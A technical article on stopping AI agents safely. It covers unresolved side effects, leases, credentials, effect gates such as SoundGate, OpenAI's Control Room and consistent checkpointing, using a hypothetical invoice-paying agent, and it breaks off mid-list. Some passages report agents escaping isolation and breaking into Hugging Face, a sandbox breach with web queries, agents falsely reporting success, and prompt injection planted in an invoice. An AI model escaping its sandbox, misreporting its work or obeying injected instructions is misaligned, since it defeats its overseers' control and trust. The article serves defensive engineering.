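# Shutting down an AI agent: checkpoints, unresolved actions, locks, credentials and authorized resumption

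## What an agent leaves behind when it is stopped

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools over many steps. The model alone only produces text. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot reach a database or a bank account, so *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) does not count it as an agent until surrounding software supplies memory, tools and a loop. That software, called the harness, keeps the agent's state and carries out its tool calls. It sends the model the task and the history so far, and the model returns a request, such as to pay a certain invoice. The harness makes the call, adds the result to the history and calls the model again for the next step. De Macedo's *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) also requires a harness to manage which text the model receives and to contain at least one control, such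 as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model follows instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, similarly describes an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools.

### Why ending the process is not enough

An agent acts mostly on other people's machines. An external side effect is a change the agent makes outside its own state, such as a payment, an email or a database write. Once the harness has sent the request, whether the change happens depends on the receiver, and killing the harness does not recall the request.

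Even local work can continue after an agent is stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports a test on a desktop harness that Joshi built. When a Ctrl-C arrived while the agent was running a 30-second command, the harness immediately recorded "aborted before completion". But the command kept running and finished its side effect, and the process exited about 30 seconds later with the code that normally signals success. This happened in all three runs.

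That result comes from one harness, tested by its own builder, but the fault is common. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, with small programs that contain no model. One test cancels a run while a tool is working on a separate thread and logs when the tool's action takes effect. In all five Python frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, the action took effect after the caller had been told the run was cancelled. When the tool ran as asynchronous code, which Python can interrupt, cancellation worked in the three frameworks Khan tried. It still failed in the JavaScript version of LangGraph, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt such code from outside. Whether cancelling a run stops the tool therefore depends on a programming detail that the person cancelling it can't see. Khan's tests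 show that the failure exists and how it happens, but they don't measure how often it occurs in live deployments.

Other systems offer weaker guarantees about cancellation. In A2A, a protocol that agents use to hand tasks to one another, an attempt to cancel a task may fail ("success is not guaranteed"), and no single command cancels everything, according to the comparison of frameworks in *Airlock* (2026). In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message continue processing it after a cancellation.

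The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, notes that such requirements rarely specify what a safe state is. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements to stop, and none fully specifies what the operator must preserve or when operation may resume.

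### The invoice agent at 10:00:00

In a hypothetical example, a company runs an agent that pays supplier invoices and makes a tool call every 4 seconds. At 10:00:00, the agent receives a stop order, which is an instruction from a person or a monitor to stop acting.

Up to that moment, the harness has been saving checkpoints, which are durable copies of the agent's state from which its work can continue. It also holds a lease on the record of the supplier it is paying. A lease is a claim that expires after a set time unless the holder renews it, whereas a lock is an exclusive claim that lasts until somebody releases it. The lease comes with a fencing token, a number that rises with each grant, so that the database can reject writes from an earlier holder. The agent accesses the company's systems with an access token, which is a temporary credential unrelated to the fencing token.

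| Time | Event | Position when the stop order arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 09:52:00 | The identity service issues a 15-minute access token | 7 minutes of validity left |
| 09:59:30 | The harness completes checkpoint 42, after invoice 17 | 30 seconds old |
| 09:59:40 | The harness renews the 60-second lease on the supplier's record, fencing token 33 | 40 seconds left |
| 09:59:58 | The agent sends the payment of 12,400 euros for invoice 18 | No reply |

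A helper agent also holds a token derived from the first one.

Suppose an administrator now kills the process and does nothing else. Checkpoint 42 survives on disk, but it has no record of the calls the agent made afterwards. At one call every 4 seconds, there were about seven, including the payment of invoice 18. An agent restarted from this checkpoint would treat the invoice as unpaid and may well pay it again. Deleting the saved state would be no better, because the company would lose both the agent's place in the work and material it needs to find out what went wrong. *The hidden identity challenge of agentic AI*, a commentary in SC Media, notes that once a short-lived agent is gone, investigators have only the evidence the organization preserved while it ran.

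The payment itself is an unresolved effect, meaning an external side effect that the agent requested but whose outcome nobody knows. Without a reply from the bank, the company can't tell whether the bank carried out the payment, refused it or never received the request. If the company assumes the payment failed, it may send 12,400 euros twice. If it assumes the payment succeeded, the supplier may go unpaid. Payments are the clearest example. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) adds jobs that the agent scheduled for next week and half-finished tasks it passed to another agent, and advises sorting them by whether anyone can still undo them.

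The lease does the least damage here. For 40 seconds a colleague cannot correct the supplier's bank details, and then the lease expires. If the harness had taken a lock instead, the colleague would have to wait until somebody noticed. Joshi describes a run that was killed just after it took its lock but before it had set up its kill-signal handler, which left both the lock and a running command behind. Forcing the lock open in that situation would let a second worker in while the old command was still writing.

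The agent also leaves credentials behind. Its access token works until 10:07:00 for whoever holds it, even if the agent no longer exists. At the agent's pace, that is enough time for 105 more calls. Killing the agent's process does not invalidate the helper's token either. Both tokens still need to be revoked, which means ending their validity before they expire.

Seven minutes is harmless by the standards of present practice. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports figures from Arrakis Security, a vendor that examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days and still had their credentials. Nineteen percent used keys and tokens that never expired. A request from outside the company could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents, through a web address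 that did not verify the sender. Arrakis has a commercial interest in such numbers, and the dormant agents could include some that run only once a quarter and have not been forgotten. Even so, it seems common for agents to keep their credentials after they fall out of use.

### Kinds of stop

People use "stop" for several different events, and what should happen to the leftovers depends on which of them has occurred.

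A pause stops the agent temporarily, with the intention of continuing. The usual case is an approval step, where, as Khan describes it, the framework suspends the run, saves its state and resumes once a person has decided. During a short pause, it can make sense to keep the lease and the credentials. A cancellation permanently ends one task but leaves the agent available for others, so the task's claims should be released, but the agent can keep its identity.

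A crash is a stop that nobody ordered, so recovery software normally tries to continue from the last good state. That is a reasonable default after a power cut, provided somebody checks the unresolved effects first, but it is dangerous after a stop order. Joshi warns of a harness in which the marker for "this run crashed" survives a deliberate stop, so the next restart continues the work that a person had halted. Joshi tags this case as believed, not tested. In the example, an automatic restart at 10:00:05 would load checkpoint 42 and go straight to invoice 18. The system should therefore keep the reason for a stop in durable storage next to the state. After a stop order, the agent should run again only on a resumption authorization, which is an explicit, recorded decision by an entitled person that the agent may continue, specifying from which state and with which powers.

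In a planned shutdown, the operator can let the agent finish the invoice it is working on, wait for the bank's reply, save a fresh checkpoint and release its lease. Perez uses the process plant as the model of a stop that has to follow a sequence. In an emergency shutdown, the operator can't wait for these steps and puts preventing further effects first, even if that leaves more to clean up. An emergency also raises questions that can be settled in advance when a shutdown is planned. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to press the button when the agent is part of purchased software, and notes that the shutdown may take down services that depend on the agent.

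Retiring an agent permanently requires removing all its credentials and every arrangement by which something else could start it. Work the agent did without being asked is harder to find. Help Net Security describes an agent that keeps a customer record current, which a renewal system reads every Monday; some weeks after the agent is deleted, a quote goes out based on stale data. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the service provider Concentrix recommends reviewing the last 60 days of activity first, then deactivating the agent and archiving its prompts and context without fully removing it. Another specialist in the same article, Will Pocknell of Insight, would clean up its artifacts until it is almost as if the agent had never existed. Their advice conflicts on whether to keep the agent's records. Help Net Security also describes a loan applicant whose lawyer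 asks, two years later, why an agent turned her down. This example supports removing the agent's access but keeping the evidence, as Bourgault's approach would.

### Why the agent should not shut itself down

An agent cannot always be relied on to clean up after itself, even though its history contains the most detail about what it was doing. Telling it to finish, release everything and log out may work for a healthy agent in a planned shutdown, but agents are often stopped because they are not healthy. A crashed agent cannot release anything. A faulty one would run the clean-up with the same fault that led to the stop, and de Macedo notes that agents which hit an obstacle sometimes falsely report success. If the model is following instructions that an attacker planted in an invoice, the attacker in effect decides whether it gives up its credentials when asked.

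An operator also cannot count on an agent to obey an instruction to stop. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* therefore asks developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points in their controls. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a direct test of compliance, in which an agent receives a halt notice in the middle of a task and passes if it issues no further command. The test is useful, but the invoice agent could pass it while the payment for invoice 18 was still on its way to the bank. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* makes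 the more basic point that an instruction to stop achieves little if the agent can keep using its tools.

A shutdown controller, a component outside the agent, should therefore do this work. It needs its own identity because it will revoke the agent's credentials and so cannot depend on them. It also needs controls to act on, chiefly an effect gate, which sits outside the agent and admits or refuses each external side effect. Khan argues that the gate belongs outside the framework because the framework's own control flow is the part that fails.

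OpenAI built a similar control for its research systems and described it in *Control Room* in November 2026. Each research job receives an identifier, and whenever the job asks a model for output, the servers that run the model check with Control Room whether the job may continue. Within 35 seconds of an order to stop, Control Room starts refusing permission. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check at the model servers because research code is decentralized and changes too often to carry a critical safeguard. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the stopped job's process may keep running and that OpenAI has published no independent test results. Cutting off the model in this way would keep the invoice agent from choosing a next step but would not change the payment, the lease or either access token, so a controller for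 that agent also has to reach the bank, the database and the identity service.

A controller can fail, and its power to revoke any agent's credentials makes it an obvious target for attackers. OpenAI handles failure by having the servers refuse all requests when Control Room goes down. This is the safer default, but an outage then halts every job that depends on the controller. A controller also lacks the agent's knowledge of the task. It can use the agent's notes on invoice 18 to decide what to ask the bank, but it should take the outcome from the bank's records.

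## Blocking new actions at the moment of the stop

If a shutdown controller saves the invoice agent's state before blocking new actions, the saved state can be out of date by the time the copy finishes. Suppose the controller starts copying the agent's history at 10:00:00 and needs 5 seconds. Assume also that the harness makes one call every 4 seconds without waiting for the bank's overdue reply about invoice 18. Its last call went out at 09:59:58, so the next goes out at 10:00:02, during the copy. If that call updates the supplier's balance, the company's accounts contain a change that the saved history may lack. A second copy doesn't help, because another call goes out at 10:00:06. A list of the agent's leases and tokens can also go out of date, because a running agent can take another lease or start another helper while the controller works through the list.

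The controller therefore has to block new actions before it saves or releases anything. How much it blocks depends on where the stop takes effect along the agent's path.

### Where a stop can take effect

| Place | What the stop blocks | What can continue in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: a message tells the agent to stop | Nothing by force | Every call, if the model ignores or misreads the message |
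| Process: the operating system ends the harness | New steps by that harness | The payment at the bank, the helper agent, an automatic restart |
| Model access: the model's servers refuse further output | New decisions by the model | Calls the model has already requested, and scripts that need no model |
| Tool gateway: a relay for the agent's tool calls refuses them | New calls that go through the relay | Calls it has already passed on, and connections that go around it |
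| Effect gate: a check refuses each external side effect | New effects that tools submit to it | Effects it has already admitted, and tools that act without submitting |

A message in the prompt is worth sending in a planned shutdown because a healthy agent may use it to finish neatly, but the shutdown can't depend on it. Ending the process has the great advantage of needing no cooperation from the agent, but it affects only one machine. The helper agent runs in its own process, and if the company uses software that restarts failed programs, the harness may be running again within seconds.

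Refusing model output works well when many different programs rely on the same few models, but less well when a single response can set off a lot of work. If the invoice agent has just written a script that pays the remaining invoices in a loop, the script will run to the end even with the model switched off.

A tool gateway and an effect gate both stand between the agent and outside systems, and one product can serve as both. A plain gateway checks whether the agent may use a given tool at that moment. An effect gate also records the status of each effect, so it can hold a payment while a person decides and still refuse it if a slow thread resubmits it an hour later.

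Vendors use the term "kill switch" for controls that work in different places. The Indian Express article *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* lists Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the companies that have developed kill switches, but a buyer can't judge coverage from the term. CrowdStrike is best known for security software that runs on a customer's own computers, where the obvious control is to end a process or disconnect a machine from the network. MuleSoft sells gateways for traffic between business systems, where the obvious control is to refuse a call. Software on the customer's computers would miss an agent that runs on a supplier's servers, and a gateway would miss a script that connects directly to the bank. A vendor's claim that its product stops agents is unverified until the customer has tested it with a payment in progress and a helper running.

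### Refusing model output: Control Room

OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026, is a well-documented example of a stop at the model. OpenAI says it connects every research workload that gets output from a model, including training, evaluation and data processing.

A job must register under an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is acceptably safe, to get the identifier that the model servers check. ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) describes how a stop order from a person or a monitoring system marks that identifier as stopped. The researcher's program can keep sending requests, but the servers refuse them. One order is enough for a job that uses several models because, as CIOL reports, the stop applies to all servers working under the same identifier.

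The 35-second limit comes from a caching layer, which stores permissions and reuses them for a short time to handle the volume of requests. A server can therefore keep acting on a permission after Control Room has withdrawn it. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay. Storing permissions for a shorter time would reduce it but send more traffic to the central service.

If a stop needs *D* seconds to take effect and the agent makes one call every *p* seconds, the agent can make at most *D/p* further calls, rounded up. With a 35-second delay and one call every 4 seconds, *D/p* is 8.75, so the invoice agent can make up to nine more calls, any of which could be another payment. In the example it makes all nine, one every 4 seconds from 10:00:02 to 10:00:34.

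The formula assumes one call per model response. If the model requests two calls at a time, the limit is 18, and a helper working at the same pace doubles it again. If one of the nine calls starts a script like the one that pays invoices in a loop, external side effects have no fixed limit. A delay at the model therefore limits how many more decisions the model makes, but does not necessarily limit the side effects of those decisions.

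At launch, the rule that the servers refuse all requests while Control Room is down applied only to research on frontier models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The rest of OpenAI's research was to follow within days. The Insider also reports that OpenAI checks continually for models running outside the system. These checks are necessary because Control Room can't stop a job whose requests never reach it. Control Room doesn't cover models that OpenAI serves to the public, and Raj reports that they run on more centralized infrastructure with its own means of taking a model down.

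The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order, and hours can pass before that. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced the system, the company's monitoring raised an alert about a training run, and a human reviewer acknowledged it within three minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. NDTV reports that someone stopped it by hand about 2.5 hours later and quotes OpenAI on the resulting "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The invoice agent would make 2,250 calls in that time.

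Faster refusal at the servers would have saved little of those 2.5 hours unless the alert itself had triggered the refusal. Control Room allows this, since a monitoring system can order a stop without waiting for a person. OpenAI's monitoring rules from earlier in 2026 were slower. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaced a concern. For the most serious alerts, it gave its teams another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before it expected them to pause the activity. If both periods were used in full, the invoice agent could make 900 calls before anyone ordered a stop. Automatic stops avoid this wait but will sometimes halt harmless work. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how many jobs Control Room has stopped or how many of those stops followed false alerts, so it is unknown how often this happens there.

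### What a stop means inside an agent framework

Refusing model output does not settle what the agent's own software does with calls the model has already requested. Khan's *Stop Means Stop*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, examines this question closely. It turns the everyday meaning of "stop" into four clauses, each of which a test can show to be broken:

- B1, approval: no effect that needs approval takes place between the pause and the person's decision.
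- B2, rejection: an effect that the person rejects never takes place.
- B3, resumption: each effect takes place at most once.
- B4, cancellation and timeout: once the caller has learned of the stop, no further effect of the run takes place.

An effect takes place when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when it sends the request that captures a payment. A tool may therefore keep computing after a cancellation without breaking B4, as long as it changes nothing outside. No framework formally promises the four clauses. Khan infers them from function names, practitioners' guidance and documentation such as LangGraph's, which describes an approval step as pausing the whole graph of tasks. Khan therefore calls the failures a mismatch with what operators expect and leaves it to the maintainers to say whether they are bugs, though the company would have paid the invoice either way.

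Khan's probes are model-free test programs. Each one builds the smallest workflow that could break a clause and writes to a log at the point where a real tool would act. Khan set the failure criterion before running each probe and got the same results in at least three separate computing environments.

| Framework and version | Another branch acts during an approval pause | A tool acts after a reported timeout |
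|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No, and it rejects timeouts on tools it can't interrupt |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval step before the action | No, but it reports the timeout only after the tool has acted |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes |

Khan calls the failure during an approval pause a sibling leak. Suppose the invoice agent's next step has two branches, one that requests approval for a payment and one that emails the supplier that the money is on its way. The framework pauses the first branch but lets the second continue, so the email goes out without waiting for a decision. Rejecting the payment can't unsend it. Deciding faster wouldn't help either, because in every failing run the second branch finished before the framework returned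 control to anyone who could enter a decision.

In a larger LangGraph test, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows, each with one approval step. All 577 effects that ran alongside the approval step took place during the pause, but none of the 363 placed after it on the same path did, nor did any of the 331 on other branches that were due in a later step. A developer who uses LangGraph can keep actions that need approval from running during the pause by placing them all after the approval step, although this relies on nobody making a mistake.

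The late effects in the table's last column and the orphaned effects that threaded tools produce after a cancellation both break B4. They usually involve one call that was already under way, so Khan ranks them below the sibling leak. But they matter more for a stop order, because an operator would try cancelling the run. Khan also found that both versions of LangGraph can repeat an effect when a run resumes, which breaks B3.

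To see whether real models trigger the sibling leak, Khan gave four of them three tasks that tend to produce the dangerous combination of calls, an action that needs approval and a harmless lookup requested together. The calls then went through a LangGraph workflow with the approval request on one branch and the action on another. The action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened in 133 of the 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 of 300 with Llama 3.3 70B and 26 of 300 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek's model never combined the calls, and no leaks occurred in its runs.

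Every combined request led to a leak, but we can learn little about models from this because Khan had built the workflow with the action beside the approval step, where the random workflows had already shown that LangGraph would let it through. The preprint describes the 100% figure as close to what the mechanism predicts. How often a model combines the calls is uncertain, and the figure is much lower for everyday tasks than for the ones Khan chose. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, two models produced 71 batches of calls that included an action needing approval, and none also contained a lookup. The models mostly gathered information first and then acted one step at a time.

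The leak could cause harm because a model can put two consequential actions into the same batch. GPT-4o did so in 9 of its 52 batches on τ-bench. When Khan gave it tasks made up of two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Paying a supplier and emailing a confirmation is a task of this kind. Khan also searched public bug trackers and found 13 direct reports of related failures, but none describes an action that took place while a person was deciding. The leak is real in the tested versions, but nobody has measured how often it does damage in live deployments.

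Khan ran the same kinds of test on Temporal, an engine that records the result of each completed step so that a workflow can continue after a crash, and found that it solved only part of the problem. Temporal did not repeat an effect when it replayed a workflow. But a second branch still acted while the first was waiting for approval, and a tool still acted after a timeout. When a run was cancelled, a tool that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and did nothing further, but one that didn't report back carried out its action after the caller had seen the run cancelled. Khan does not count these results as a breach of Temporal's guarantees, because Temporal documents its rules for cancellation and timeouts and does not guarantee that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

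### SoundGate and the condition it depends on

Khan explains the sibling leak with an argument about scheduling. If branches can act at the same time and an approval step pauses only its own branch, a framework has three options. It can make the other branches wait, which gives up the speed of parallel work. It can let them act during the pause. Or it can run a check before each effect, one that works regardless of the order in which the framework runs the branches. This check could be built into the framework, but then each framework would need its own, and its developers would have to keep it working through every update.

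SoundGate, Khan's own effect gate, is a separate program that applies this check. Before a tool acts, a small piece of code around it, called a wrapper, submits the intended effect. The submission names the run and says whether the effect needs approval. It also carries an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when software repeats a request, so that the receiver carries the request out only once. SoundGate then makes its checks in a fixed order:

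1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the effect.
2. If it has already released an effect with this run and key, it refuses the effect as a duplicate.
3. If a person has already rejected the effect, it refuses it again.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the effect until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise it releases the effect, and only then does the tool act.

In the invoice example, the shutdown controller cancels the run at the gate at 10:00:00. The gate drops anything it was holding and refuses the call at 10:00:02 and every later one, including calls from threads that the framework failed to stop. Once the gate has recorded the cancellation, it admits no new effects, whereas a 35-second delay would allow up to nine further calls. The gate had already released the payment for invoice 18 at 09:59:58, and Khan says that no such control can affect a released payment that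 is waiting for its reply.

An effect can also take place after the stop even if SoundGate follows all its rules. A tool could receive permission just before the cancellation, stall for a few seconds and then send its request. The controller should therefore assume that any released effect that has no confirmed outcome may still occur.

Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, and none leaked. The gate also suppressed every failure that the probes had found in the six frameworks. To check whether it disrupted normal work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench tasks with the gate approving everything at once. It released all 20 writes, with a typical delay of about 1 millisecond each. Eight of the 20 tasks had different outcomes than they did without the gate. Khan attributes this to the models' own variability, which is plausible because the gate refused nothing, but 20 tasks are too few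 to confirm it. During development, randomized tests of the decision logic exposed an error that could release the same effect twice. Formal model checking then found a second error, in which the gate could record a rejection for an effect it had already released. Khan fixed both. The results are encouraging, but Khan designed both the tests and the gate, so independent replication would add more than further proofs.

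This works only if every effect passes through the gate. The Python wrapper is 22 lines long, but a company has to find every tool that needs it, and Khan considers this the real effort of adoption. A tool that a developer forgot to wrap will act without any check, and nothing will reveal the omission. The operating system can expose it by letting the tool's process connect only to the gate, so that an unwrapped tool gets an error the first time it tries to reach the bank. Payments that the gate has released then need another route to the bank, such as a forwarding service beside the gate. Network rules don't cover shared files and memory, which another program might act on, so Khan also closed those channels with separate restrictions on what the tool's process may do.

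The gate must also fail safely. A wrapper that can't reach SoundGate refuses to act, so an outage halts the company's payments. When Khan killed the gate mid-session and restarted it, the gate still refused the effects it had released earlier and the runs that Khan had cancelled.

### Letting calls finish or cutting them off

After blocking new actions, the controller still has to deal with calls that got through earlier. It can drain them, letting them finish within a time limit, or cut them off at once. If a request has already reached the bank, the bank may carry out the payment even after the connection is cut, and the company would lose the reply confirming it. It therefore makes more sense to wait for the reply on invoice 18. Cutting a call off is right when it does more harm the longer it runs and breaking the connection ends that harm, as with an upload of customer files or the script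 that pays invoices in a loop.

Linux and similar operating systems offer a signal for each approach. SIGTERM is a request to end, which a program can ignore or respond to by saving its work and closing its connections. SIGKILL ends the process immediately, so the process can't save anything or record a reply. But it also ends the worker threads that the frameworks in Khan's tests left running, which prevents any requests those threads have not yet sent. Neither signal affects a request that has already left the machine.

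Kubernetes, a system for running programs on groups of machines, combines the two. When an operator tells it to remove a program, it sends SIGTERM, waits for a grace period and then sends SIGKILL to whatever is still running. The grace period is 30 seconds by default, and any clean-up command that Kubernetes runs before SIGTERM uses up part of it. A common mistake is to start the program through a shell script that doesn't pass SIGTERM on, so the program keeps working normally until SIGKILL ends it.

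This arrangement suits web servers, which run out of work once the system stops sending them requests, but an agent creates its own work. If the invoice agent's harness ignores SIGTERM, or finishes its current task before responding, the agent can make up to eight more calls during a 30-second grace period. If the controller has closed the effect gate first, none of those calls can make a payment, and the grace period only gives the bank time to reply. If the bank replies by 10:00:30, its reply settles invoice 18. Otherwise, Kubernetes ends the process and the payment remains an unresolved effect.

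Once the gate is closed, the operator can shorten the grace period to a second or two in an emergency. At worst, this loses a reply that the company can request from the bank later. Forcing the removal with a grace period of zero is riskier, because Kubernetes then deletes its record of the program without waiting for confirmation that the program has ended. If the machine has lost contact with the rest of the system, the agent may still be running there after it has disappeared from the operator's screen.

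## Keeping the last consistent checkpoint

Once the shutdown controller has closed the effect gate, it can decide which saved state to keep. The newest may be unusable. At 09:59:59, while the payment of invoice 18 was waiting for the bank's reply, the harness started writing checkpoint 43. This harness completes a checkpoint only when every call in it has a result, and at 10:00:30 Kubernetes ended the process with the reply still missing. The company now has fragments of checkpoint 43 and a complete checkpoint 42, which lacks the last seven calls.

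### What makes a checkpoint consistent

An agent's state consists of the history of messages and tool results, the files it has changed, its long-term memory, its task list and the state of any helper agents. A harness copies these parts one after another. If the agent keeps working during the copying, the copies come from different moments and may contradict each other.

Groups of computers that work together have the same problem, since nobody can photograph all of them at the same instant. In 1985, Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, presented an algorithm that records a usable state of the whole system while it runs. The copies don't have to come from the same instant, but they do have to form a consistent cut. A cut *C* is the set of events that the copies include. It is consistent if it also includes everything that led to those events:

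If event *e* is in *C* and *f* → *e*, then *f* is in *C*.

The arrow means "happened before". It holds when *f* came earlier than *e* in the same component, when *f* is the sending of a message and *e* its receipt, or when a chain of such steps leads from *f* to *e*. A consistent cut therefore never contains the receipt of a message without its sending. The lecture material *Big Data and Distributed Computing* illustrates an inconsistent cut with a student who walks from one place to another. If the first place is copied before the student leaves and the second is copied after the student arrives, the student appears in both copies.

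Suppose the invoice agent asks its helper at 09:59:50 to check a supplier's bank details and gets an answer three seconds later. The harness could save either of these cuts:

| Part | Consistent cut | Inconsistent cut |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's history | Contains the question, no answer yet | Contains the question and the answer |
| Agent's task list | Check still open | Check done |
| Helper's state | From before the question arrived | From before the question arrived |
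| Messages in transit | The question | None |

A cut is inconsistent if the agent has a helper's answer but the helper has no record of the question. After a restore, the helper could not make sense of a follow-up such as "and the second account?" A cut can be consistent when it includes a question that nobody has received yet, but the checkpoint must save that question too, or the restored agent will wait for an answer that never comes. The same rule applies to files and memory. If the checkpoint includes a receipt for invoice 17, the history must include the payment, and if it includes a memory entry, the history must include the message the entry came from.

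Chandy and Lamport's algorithm finds such a cut without pausing the system. One component saves its state and sends a marker on each outgoing connection before any further messages. When another component receives its first marker, it saves its own state and sends markers in the same way. On each of its other incoming connections, it then saves the messages in transit, which are those that arrive before that connection's marker. The algorithm needs connections that deliver every message in order. After a stop order, the controller can more simply pause the agent and its helpers and then copy everything, including the messages waiting between them.

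The bank won't pause or send markers. Checkpoint 42 is consistent on its own, since it ends after invoice 17 and contains nothing later. But if the bank has received the payment request for invoice 18, then checkpoint 42 and the bank's books together form an inconsistent cut, in which the bank has received a request that the agent has no record of sending. No method of saving the agent's state can prevent this, because the company can roll back the agent but not the bank. A harness with a looser rule might have completed checkpoint 43 with the payment request sent and unanswered. That checkpoint would have been more useful and still consistent, because consistency doesn't require every effect to have a known outcome.

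### Ways of saving state

Most agent software saves its state between turns or steps, when no tool should be running. Inspect, the evaluation software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), works this way. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, it saves the agent's messages and other registered values, selected directories from the agent's isolated working environment, and the event history. An operator can ask for a checkpoint after a number of turns, a period of time or an amount of text, but Inspect always waits for the next turn boundary, so a ten-minute tool call can delay the checkpoint by up to ten minutes. Checkpoints don't cover running programs, open network connections or external side effects.

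LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework work in rounds, running all the branches that are ready and writing a checkpoint when the round ends. Microsoft's checkpoint includes the messages queued for the next round, so it preserves messages in transit inside the workflow. Neither framework saves the files that a shell command changed or the programs it left running. Tools may also still be running when a round ends. For example, a worker thread that survives a cancellation can change a file after the framework has saved its state.

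An operating-system snapshot captures much more. CRIU, a Linux tool, freezes a group of processes and writes their memory and open files to disk so that they can later continue from the same instruction. *Planarian* (2026) combines CRIU with snapshots of the file system. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), E2B, a company that rents out isolated environments for agents, pauses the whole environment and saves its files and memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that a CRIU checkpoint takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds even when it saves only changes, and that the method is safe only if the process holds no long-lived external state. For example, a snapshot preserves the agent's end of an open connection to the bank, but the bank has long since closed its end by the time of a restore.

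How much an agent needs from these snapshots depends on its work. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, replayed recorded runs of coding agents, crashed each one at a random point and restored it from different kinds of checkpoint. They used 100 tasks per benchmark that the agent could solve without a crash. The share of runs that still ended correctly was:

| What the checkpoint contained | Terminal-Bench, two agents | SWE-bench, one agent |
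|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 8% and 13% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% and 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and processes, as needed | 100% | 100% |

Terminal-Bench tasks run on the command line and often depend on a program running in the background. SWE-bench tasks involve correcting a software project, so almost everything that matters is in the files. In a smaller test with a live model instead of a recording, conversation-only recovery rose from 6% to 28%, because the agent sometimes noticed what was missing and repaired it. Recovery with files fell from 48% to 34%, because some of the agent's repairs caused more problems. The invoice agent works mainly through calls to other systems, so restoring the conversation and files would probably be enough unless it has started a script.

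Saving everything after every turn is safe but slow. With 96 environments on one machine, it made runs take up to 3.78 times as long. Crab, a system by Wu and colleagues, saves only lasting changes to files and processes, and more than three quarters of turns made no such changes. When a turn ends and the agent requests its next step from the model, Crab saves the state while the model is working. It then holds back the model's reply until the checkpoint is complete, so the agent can't move on from an unsaved state. Across 2,063 hand-labelled turns, Crab detected every change that a restore would need. Runs with one crash each took at most 1.9% longer than runs without a crash or checkpoints.

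These figures measure recovery inside the isolated environment. If a command was running when the environment crashed, Crab restores the earlier state and issues the command again. This is correct for a command that changes only local files, because the restore undoes whatever the first attempt did. But if the command pays invoice 18, issuing it again could pay the supplier twice.

Durable execution replaces the snapshot with a log of events. Temporal, for example, logs the start of each step as well as its result. After a crash, it runs the workflow's code from the beginning, but for each completed step it supplies the recorded result instead of running the step again. The code continues from the first step without a result. This works only if the code makes the same decisions each time, so anything that can vary, such as a model's answer or the time of day, must be recorded as a step. The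 replay can also fail if the workflow's code changes after the crash.

Crab uses a similar trick when an agent's memory is older than its files. It answers the agent's repeated requests with saved model replies until the agent has caught up.

A log has one clear advantage when the agent is stopped, because it would show the payment of invoice 18 as started but unfinished. But Temporal retries unfinished steps by default, so the company has to turn off retries for payments where the bank can't detect duplicates.

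| Method | What it captures | What it loses | What it shows of invoice 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot between turns or rounds | History, task list, sometimes files | Running programs and calls in progress | Nothing, in checkpoint 42 |
| Operating-system snapshot | Files, memory and running programs | Everything beyond the machine | A waiting call, if taken after 09:59:58 |
| Replayed event log | Results of completed steps, starts of unfinished ones | Files and memory that no step recorded | A payment without a result |

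### Writing a checkpoint safely

A stop or a power cut can come while the harness is writing a checkpoint. If the harness overwrites the old file, the interruption can destroy both versions. A safe write takes five steps:

1. Write the new checkpoint to a new file and leave the old one alone.
2. Compute a checksum, a short value derived from the contents, and store it with the file. A later mismatch reveals missing or damaged data.
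3. Flush the file to disk. Operating systems hold recent writes in memory for a while, and a power cut would erase them.
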